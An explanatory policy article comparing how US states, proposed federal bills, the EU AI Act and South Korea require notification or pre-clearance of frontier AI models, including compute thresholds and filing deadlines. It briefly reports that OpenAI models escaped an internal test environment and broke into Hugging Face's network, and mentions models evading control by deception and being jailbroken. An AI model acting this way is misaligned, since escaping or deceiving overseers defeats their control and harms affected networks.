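# Notification and Pre-Clearance of Frontier AI Deployments

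## Forms of advance review and where they apply

Advance review of frontier AI covers the legal rules and government practices under which the developer of a highly capable AI model answers to a public authority, or to the public, before the model is released. In the mildest form, the developer publishes a document about how it manages risk and then releases the model when it chooses. In the strictest, it cannot release the model until an official approves it. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) notes that other industries already work this way, since drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. In the United States, the AI rules now in force are mild, and the stricter ones are in bills that have not been enacted.

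### Frontier models and the stages of release

A foundation model, such as the models behind chatbots, is trained on very broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon and one that evades human control by deception. The paper excludes narrow models, such as one built only to search for toxic molecules, because more targeted rules may suit them better.

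The word "could" matters because nobody knows for certain before release what a new model can do, so a rule confined to models with proven dangerous abilities would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their wording was too loose for a statute and suggested that regulators might start with models trained on very large amounts of computing power. Lawmakers have since adopted several different tests, and a model that meets a law's test is a covered model under that law.

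Releasing a model usually takes several steps. Training comes first and sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Staff then use the model internally, for testing and for the company's own work. A limited preview for chosen customers may follow. Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release of this kind in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House then began to take a closer interest in what such models could do. General release opens the model to everyone through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

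Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for a government to act before a model is released rather than wait for something to go wrong. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and the developer may fail to notice them. Once a model is in broad use, it is hard to stop people from doing harm with it. Models can also spread quickly, which helps people get around the developer's safeguards.

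That last reason is strongest for published weights, since no authority can recall files that people all over the world have copied. A model hosted on the developer's own servers can be withdrawn after release, but only crudely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company, which could not check nationality in real time, switched both off for all users within hours. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) summarizes a letter in which five senators recount the episode. The department took eighteen days to lift the restrictions fully.

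The first reason also poses a problem for reviewers. If a developer can miss a dangerous capability in its own model, so can a government team with a few weeks of access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that reviews under the current US arrangement may be too short to identify the risks.

Review that begins at release may also come too late. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released the model involved. Two days after the company disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries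 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, so it would probably not cover the breach that prompted it.

### Four forms, from weakest to strongest

The lightest duty is to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The framework sets out which severe harms the developer looks for and what it does to prevent them, though the developer may redact commercial secrets. Nobody in government has to read the framework before the model is released. It is useful because outsiders can hold the company to it afterwards.

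New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadlines depend on severity, according to CSIS. Illinois will also require a yearly external audit from 2028.

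A notification is a filing that informs an authority about a model or a planned release without asking permission. The European Union's AI Act requires notification from developers of the largest general-purpose models. The US federal version is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners. This goes beyond notification because officials get to test the model, but the company still decides whether to release it, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

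A stronger rule adds a standstill, a duty to hold the release while the review is pending. The clearest American proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill goes further than a standstill, because a release would generally also depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations.

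The strictest form of advance review requires the developer to get approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from December 2026, would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval. In practice, this form differs from notify-and-wait when the authority does not respond. Under notify-and-wait, the developer can release the model once the waiting period ends, but under a pure approval rule it must keep waiting, so a slow or understaffed agency delays the release. Both forms are pre-clearance, and legislators can turn one into the other by changing a single sentence in the statute about missed deadlines.

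The form of a review does not determine how demanding it is, since an approval requirement may stop very little if the standard attached to it is weak. Hashim and colleagues rank the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three main bills, ahead of MONITOR, which requires approval. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. MONITOR relies on independent verification organizations for the testing. The third bill, a revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models but contains no binding federal safety standards.

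### Licensing a company and clearing a model

People in this debate use "licensing" to mean several different things, including company licensing, which depends on whether a firm is fit to be in the business, and clearance, which depends on whether a particular model is fit for release.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, would require advance review of both AI companies and individual systems. It is modeled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for reapproval every ten years. Their conditions would cover who sits on the company's board,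 what other businesses it owns, and whether it bargains with a union. Each high-risk system would also need federal approval before release.

A ten-year charter gives an authority little information about a model that the company trains in year six. Model clearance covers that model, but the authority has to repeat the process for each new one, so its workload depends on how often companies release models. Officials may also hesitate to refuse a charter over a single bad test result, because doing so closes the business, whereas refusing clearance only holds back a product.

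In a third usage of "licensing", the license goes to the inspector. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would authorize a Commerce Department official to license independent organizations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A headline about "AI licensing" can therefore refer to any of the three usages, and only the second is pre-clearance of a model.

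### From the licensing debate of 2023 to the bills of 2026

Licensing entered the debate in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI publicly advocated licenses for powerful models, according to CSIS. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described licensing the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development, as one way to enforce safety standards. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed a licensing framework. Congress passed no licensing law. President Biden obtained voluntary pledges from the companies in July 2023 and issued an executive order in October. Under the order, a new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department was to set standards and test models before release. President Trump rescinded the order on his first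 day back in office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation," and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). States kept legislating, but more cautiously. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and the laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 dealt mainly with disclosure.

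Concerns about cybersecurity revived pre-release review in 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly explored government review before deployment, for the first time under this administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe." But the order Trump signed on June 2 was voluntary. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to CAISI evaluations before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. After the summer's shutdown and the Hugging Face breach, six companies joined a further voluntary accord with the White House. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless describes the administration's practice as a "de facto" licensing system. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was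 proposing independent safety tests backed by government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The federal interest is narrower than it was in 2023, however. The order's test for a covered model covers only cyber capabilities, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had also worried about biological weapons, disinformation and loss of control.

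### The American regimes compared

As of December 2026 the main American laws, practices and bills with a bearing on release line up as follows.

| Regime | Trigger | Timing | Duty to wait | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers | Standing safety framework; incident reports by severity | None | None before release |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most powerful models | Standing safety framework; incident reports in 72 hours | None | None before release |
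| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Developers of the most powerful models | Standing safety framework; yearly audits from 2028 | None | None before release |
| Federal practice under Order 14409 | NSA finding on cyber capabilities | Access up to 30 days before sharing with trusted partners | None; voluntary | None in the order; Commerce has used export controls |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Covered foundation models, new or substantially modified | Before release | 30 days, perhaps 30 more | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
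| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced AI models | Before release | Until approval | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models | Before internal or external deployment | Until government standards are met | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |

Every entry that would require developers to wait before release is a proposal. A developer that met all the state duties and declined the federal invitation could release a frontier model without any official having examined it. It is unclear whether a developer would risk doing so after June.

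The European Union's rules are broader than those of any American state. Their computing threshold is lower, and regulators can also designate models below it that pose a systemic risk, according to CSIS. The European rules also cover harms that the state laws do not, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Britain's strength is in testing, and Sanger describes its institute as far larger and more powerful than the American one.

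In Washington, the bills now pass to a new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Of the three main bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

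## Which models must be notified

Developers have to notify an authority, or wait for its answer, only if their model is covered. Lawmakers have based the tests for coverage on training compute, training cost, the developer's revenue or spending, the number of users, measured capability, and designation by an authority. Developers can know the results of some of these tests before training starts, but of others only after release.

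| Trigger | Example | Known from | Known when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations in the EU, over 10^26 in California | Training plan, later chip logs | Before training, as an estimate |
| Revenue or spending | California: over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Company accounts | After the accounting period ends |
| Training cost | AI Kill Switch Act: over $100 million at US cloud prices | Training plan and price lists | Before training, as an estimate |
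| Number of users | A factor in EU designation | Customer records | Mostly after release |
| Measured capability | Order 14409: cyber capabilities | Test results | Once a trained model exists |
| Designation | Decision of the European Commission | Notice from the authority | When the notice arrives |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

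The EU test is in Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A model belongs to the regulated class if it has "high-impact capabilities," meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities directly before training, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Narrow models are excluded regardless of size. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a chess program that took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the level at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

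American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and most of its duties apply only if the developer also passes a revenue test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, uses the same compute threshold. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the earlier federal rules and California's vetoed SB 1047 also used it.

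Engineers estimate a language model's training compute with the formula C = 6ND. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses on each piece of text, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments it learns from. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The Commission's guidelines give the same formula for dense models, in which every parameter is active. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their N is smaller than their total parameter count.

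Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. That is about seven times the EU threshold but below the American one, and the developer can calculate it before buying any computer time. The guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run begins, and a developer whose estimate is below the EU threshold must keep tracking the total during training.

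The same figure can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The guidelines put the top speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 100,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. This method is useful to inspectors because data centers keep records of chip use.

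### What counts toward the total

Training usually continues after the main run. If the developer in the example spends another 4 × 10^25 operations on later stages, the total rises to 1.12 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold. Whether the model is covered in the United States then depends on what those later stages were and which of them count under the law.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | FRONTIER Act definition |
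|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts by name |
| Making private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not named |
| Making public synthetic data | Does not count | Not named |
| Training a separate reward model | Does not count | Not named |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Not named |
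| Safety tests and red-teaming | Do not count | Not named |

If the extra compute went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, the model is covered under both American measures, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because they count that compute. The EU guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters. The updates therefore count, and on the most natural reading so do the model's attempts, including the failed ones.

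The American bill, the FRONTIER Act, is less clear if the extra compute went into synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. Its definition covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification." Data made before the original run does not obviously fit any of these, so a developer could argue that its total is still 7.2 × 10^25 and that it has no obligations under the bill.

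The EU rule leaves much less room for that argument. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Industry objected, and *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement on the grounds that there is no direct connection between the compute used to generate data and the data in the final training mix. The objection is fair as a point about accounting, since one batch of synthetic data may be used to train several models or none. But excluding synthetic data would let a developer leave a growing part of its training effort uncounted, and the Commission kept the rule.

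The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent either way. If a developer estimates 1.12 × 10^26, the true figure could be between 7.8 × 10^25 and about 1.46 × 10^26, a range that spans the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition contains no margin of error. An honest developer near the threshold may not know whether it is covered, and would be sensible to assume that it is.

Outsiders can seldom check a model's training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the N and D of the formula. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, often has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to identify a model far above the threshold,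 but not to settle the case in the example.

### Money, users, capability and designation

Revenue tests are meant to spare small companies, and revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. SB 53's test is gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, had the same figure, according to ArcaMax. A test based on the previous year's revenue is easy to apply, but a young company could train an extremely capable model a year before its revenue reached the threshold.

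The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by adding a spending test and looking back over 36 months. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the revenue test by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales. But a developer has to meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing would not be a large developer under the bill.

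Even a settled number leaves some questions open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

The AI Kill Switch Act uses training cost instead. According to Broadband Breakfast, a covered system must have cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The cost test is in effect a compute test that changes with the price of computing. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its top speed, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations, close to the 10^26 threshold. If the price halves, the same money buys twice as many operations, and the bill's reach shrinks without an amendment. The earnings test would not work for review before release, because a new system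 has no earnings from the previous year, but that matters less in a bill about emergency shutdowns.

The number of users has a similar problem, because a developer can forecast it from sales of an earlier model but can only count users after release. It is therefore better suited to identifying a modest model that has spread widely than to deciding which new models to examine. In the EU, it is one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which the Commission uses when it designates a model individually. The others include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. As enacted in 2024, the annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

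Measured capability is the test closest to what lawmakers are worried about, but it is the hardest to apply early. The developer needs a trained model and good tests, and a poor result may only mean that the testers did not bring out everything the model can do. The preamble to the AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Order 14409 nevertheless uses a capability test, with a classified benchmark for cyber skills.

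The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model falls below 10^25 operations. The Commission notes in its published answers on the AI Act that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A designated developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation, so it cannot break them without knowing they apply. If a developer instead crosses the compute threshold without notifying the Commission, its duties date from the crossing and it may face a fine. A designated developer can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

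### How many models are above each line

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). The most detailed public count, by Epoch AI in mid-2025, identified 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that were probably below but that it could not rule out. By April 2026, tens more were expected to cross that threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

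Far fewer had passed 10^26. Epoch AI's table lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though the second estimate is much more speculative. The best available figure for the end of 2026 is a projection from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which extrapolated past trends to about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 was 235.

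The lower threshold will cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research center GovAI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

An authority can use these numbers to estimate its workload roughly, but the number of filings may differ. Epoch AI counts training runs, so DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share one base model, count once. A law that treated each version as a separate model would produce more filings from the same runs. The counts also exclude unannounced models, including any that a developer uses only internally.

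In Epoch AI's central scenario, the largest training runs grow by a factor of about 4.6 a year, which makes them ten times larger in about 18 months. A notification threshold set at the size of today's largest runs would by then cover many models that nobody still thinks of as advanced.

### The case against compute

Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous models, because training methods improve and developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. The Carnegie Endowment warned that riskier models could appear below 10^26 and pointed to DeepSeek, whose latest models in October 2025 fell under that threshold. Tests by CAISI indicated that these models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. The test results are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear to be, because they show poor safeguards, which the thresholds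 were not chosen to detect. A small model with poor safeguards is dangerous only if it is also capable enough to help with something dangerous.

Distillation is a harder case. A developer trains a large parent model, then trains a smaller one on its outputs, and the smaller model picks up much of the parent's skill. If the parent is the model from the earlier example and it writes ten trillion tokens of private training text, at about two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on that text adds 1.2 × 10^24. The student's total is 9.2 × 10^24, just under the EU line, because the guidelines do not count the compute that trained the parent. If the developer had discarded one sample in five and still kept ten trillion tokens, the compute used to generate the discarded text would have put the student over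 the line. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, lists distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete.

The exclusion exists because, if a student inherited its parent's whole total, every small model distilled from a frontier model would be covered, including ones that run on a phone and can do very little. The parent will usually be covered in its own right, but the exclusion is a problem when a company keeps the parent internal and releases only the student.

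The training total under Article 51 also excludes compute that a model uses after training. A model that works on a problem for hours, or makes a hundred attempts and keeps the best, can do things that it cannot do in one quick answer. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by giving it more time and better tools, without raising that total.

Training compute had also become a less reliable guide to a model's skill. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered its large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Yet Epoch AI's rough estimates are 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5 and only 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that 3.6 updated. Both figures are above the EU threshold and below the American one, so neither law would have treated the two models differently.

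Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede these points but say the threshold is only a first filter. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy that developers can estimate fairly easily. De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk" and would add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and attention to how widely and in what form the developer releases the model.

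I find this reply convincing only where the law has something behind the filter.

In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the developer carries the burden of proof. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The argument should get easier to make for models just above the threshold, because the legal standard moves with the frontier and the threshold does not. The Commission can also designate advanced models that fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a distilled model below 10^26 is not a frontier model under the bill, whatever its test results.

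### Public and secret tests

Critics of a published compute threshold tend to overlook that it lets a developer know in advance whether its model will exceed it. The developer can then set aside time for the review and warn its customers. Under a secret capability test, it would find out only when an official contacted it. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.

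Governments have reasons to keep their tests and thresholds secret. A published set of cyber tests would show attackers what officials worry about, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Developers could also plan around a published number. But a government can publish some of its criteria and keep the rest secret. De Mooy points to export controls, where the US government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that bring a product under the rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI regime could likewise use a public compute or capability screen to determine who must notify the government, and classified tests to assess their models.

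The EU's rules are not fully predictable either, because the Commission may impose duties on a developer below 10^25. But the developer knows the criteria, and it has no duties until the Commission notifies it.

### Who can change a threshold

In the EU, the Commission can change the thresholds without the full legislative process. Article 51 directs it to amend them, and to add benchmarks, when technical progress makes this necessary. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects.

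The Commission has had the power to change the threshold for some time but has been slow to use it. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In August, De Mooy still gave the EU threshold as 10^25.

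California leaves the decision to its legislature. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds still fit. Annual reports are slow when the largest training runs may grow more than fourfold between them, but they do ensure that the question is reviewed regularly.

The FRONTIER Act would require an Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation, with 180 days' notice, but could not lower them. Raising the thresholds would help exclude the growing number of unremarkable models above them, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover models below them that acquire dangerous skills through efficiency gains and distillation. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, which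 is not always possible without lowering it. Representative Trahan's office outlined a revised version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the bill text had not been released.

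## What developers file, and at what stage

In the EU, the developer of a covered model may have to file its first document before training begins. In California, New York and Illinois, most documents are due at release. None of these laws requires the developer of a frontier model to wait for an official's reply.

### An EU filing under Article 52

Article 52 of the AI Act sets the EU procedure. The amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 did not change it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the next article amended after Article 50 is Article 56.

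Under Article 52, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the legal test or, if sooner, when "it becomes known that it will be met." The second date will usually come first, because a company sets aside chips for a large run well ahead and can calculate before the run ends whether the model will meet the test. *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives this as the reason for early notice. The Commission's guidelines also make it hard for a company to claim that it never did the calculation, since the two weeks run from the point at which the developer could reasonably foresee reaching the threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

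The developer in the earlier example, which planned to use 7.2 × 10^25 operations, would therefore have to file within two weeks of settling that plan. A developer that planned to stay under 10^25 operations and then added a long final stage of training would have to file within two weeks of the day it could foresee exceeding that figure.

The notification is short. It must show that the model meets the test, which in practice means giving an estimate of the training compute and explaining how the developer calculated it, including any approximations. An official can learn from it how large the model is, but very little about what it can do. The notification is mainly useful as a warning. According to Recital 112, it allows the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, to anticipate a release and start talking to the developer. This is most important, according to the recital,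 when the developer plans to publish the weights, because safeguards are harder to apply afterwards.

A developer that wants to argue that its model does not belong in the regulated class must send its arguments with the notification. A company that files at the planning stage has no model yet and can argue only from forecasts. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the regulated class. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The duties apply while the Commission decides, so a slow decision means more compliance work for the developer but does not delay the release.

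If a developer files nothing, the Commission can designate the model once it becomes aware of it, but this is difficult because outsiders can rarely establish a model's total training compute. A developer can ask for reassessment six months after a designation and, if that fails, must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 gives this right to developers whose models the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria, but does not mention developers who crossed the compute threshold and failed to rebut the presumption.

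### The Model Report

Developers describe a model's capabilities later, in a document called the Model Report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out its contents. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the Act, though adherence is not conclusive proof. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, still have these duties. They can demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

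Signatories first adopt a framework, a standing document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. The framework defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

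The Model Report covers one model. Its central requirement is that the developer justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and with what margin of safety. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, which officials can compare with later events. Finally, it must explain how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company had a say in the decision.

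In the report, the developer includes all test results that bear on the risks and explains how it ran and scored each test. For every relevant test, it adds at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that it cannot pick flattering ones. The AI Office can ask for more. The developer also compares the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to those it poses when testers have drawn out everything they can, and states what access and resources the testers had. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must explain why the Code allowed this.

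The developer also describes the techniques it plans to use over the next six months and how its upcoming models may differ from the current one. It reports changes that affect risk management more widely, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading it.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver it up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification and the wider changes, but not the test results. Officials may therefore have the developer's conclusion without the evidence for three weeks while the public is already using the model. The developer must still finish its full risk assessment before release, so only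 the delivery of the full report is delayed. The delay seems tolerable for a hosted model, but if the weights are published, three weeks is long enough for copies to spread too widely to be recalled.

The dates below illustrate the deadlines for a signatory that settles a training plan on March 1, 2027, uses all the time allowed, and puts the model on the EU market on September 1 without previewing it there first.

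| Date in 2027 | Step | What the AI Office can read |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Developer settles a plan above the threshold | Nothing yet |
| March 15 | Last day to notify | Compute estimate and method |
| April 12 | Last day to settle the framework | No more than before |
| April 19 | Last day to hand over the framework | Risk tiers and planned safeguards |
| September 1 | Release | Full Model Report, or an interim one |
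| September 22 | Last day for a delayed report | Test results and samples |

The AI Office would know of the model for more than five months before release and might see no test result until after it.

### Filings in the American states and South Korea

Under California's SB 53, the main document tied to a model is the transparency report. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must publish it before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, the role outside evaluators played, and the steps they took under their own safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a company can meet the duty with the system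 card or model card it already publishes alongside a new model, if the card contains this information.

Customers in a limited preview fall under the words "third party," so the report would seem to be due when the preview opens, which may be well before general release. The law leaves room for argument on this point. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, lists working out which uses count as deployment as one of their tasks.

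SB 53 also applies to unreleased models. A large developer's published framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger.

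The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a federal draft, explains that the New York and Illinois laws require much the same framework and transparency report. Both states set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Unlike California, they also require large developers to register with a state agency and keep their ownership and business information current. The state can use this register to identify which companies to watch and who controls them, but it contains no information about particular models.

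South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Developers of systems trained above a compute level set by decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a scheme for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. They do not need the ministry's approval before launch.

| Document | Recipient | Due | Wait for an answer? |
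|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Commission | Two weeks after meeting or foreseeing the test | No |
| EU Code: framework | AI Office | Settled at least two weeks before market | No |
| EU Code: Model Report | AI Office | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later | No |
| California, New York, Illinois: transparency report | Public | By deployment | No |
| California: internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | No |
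| New York, Illinois: ownership filing | State agency | Kept current | No |
| South Korea: risk management results | Science ministry | Over the system's life | No |

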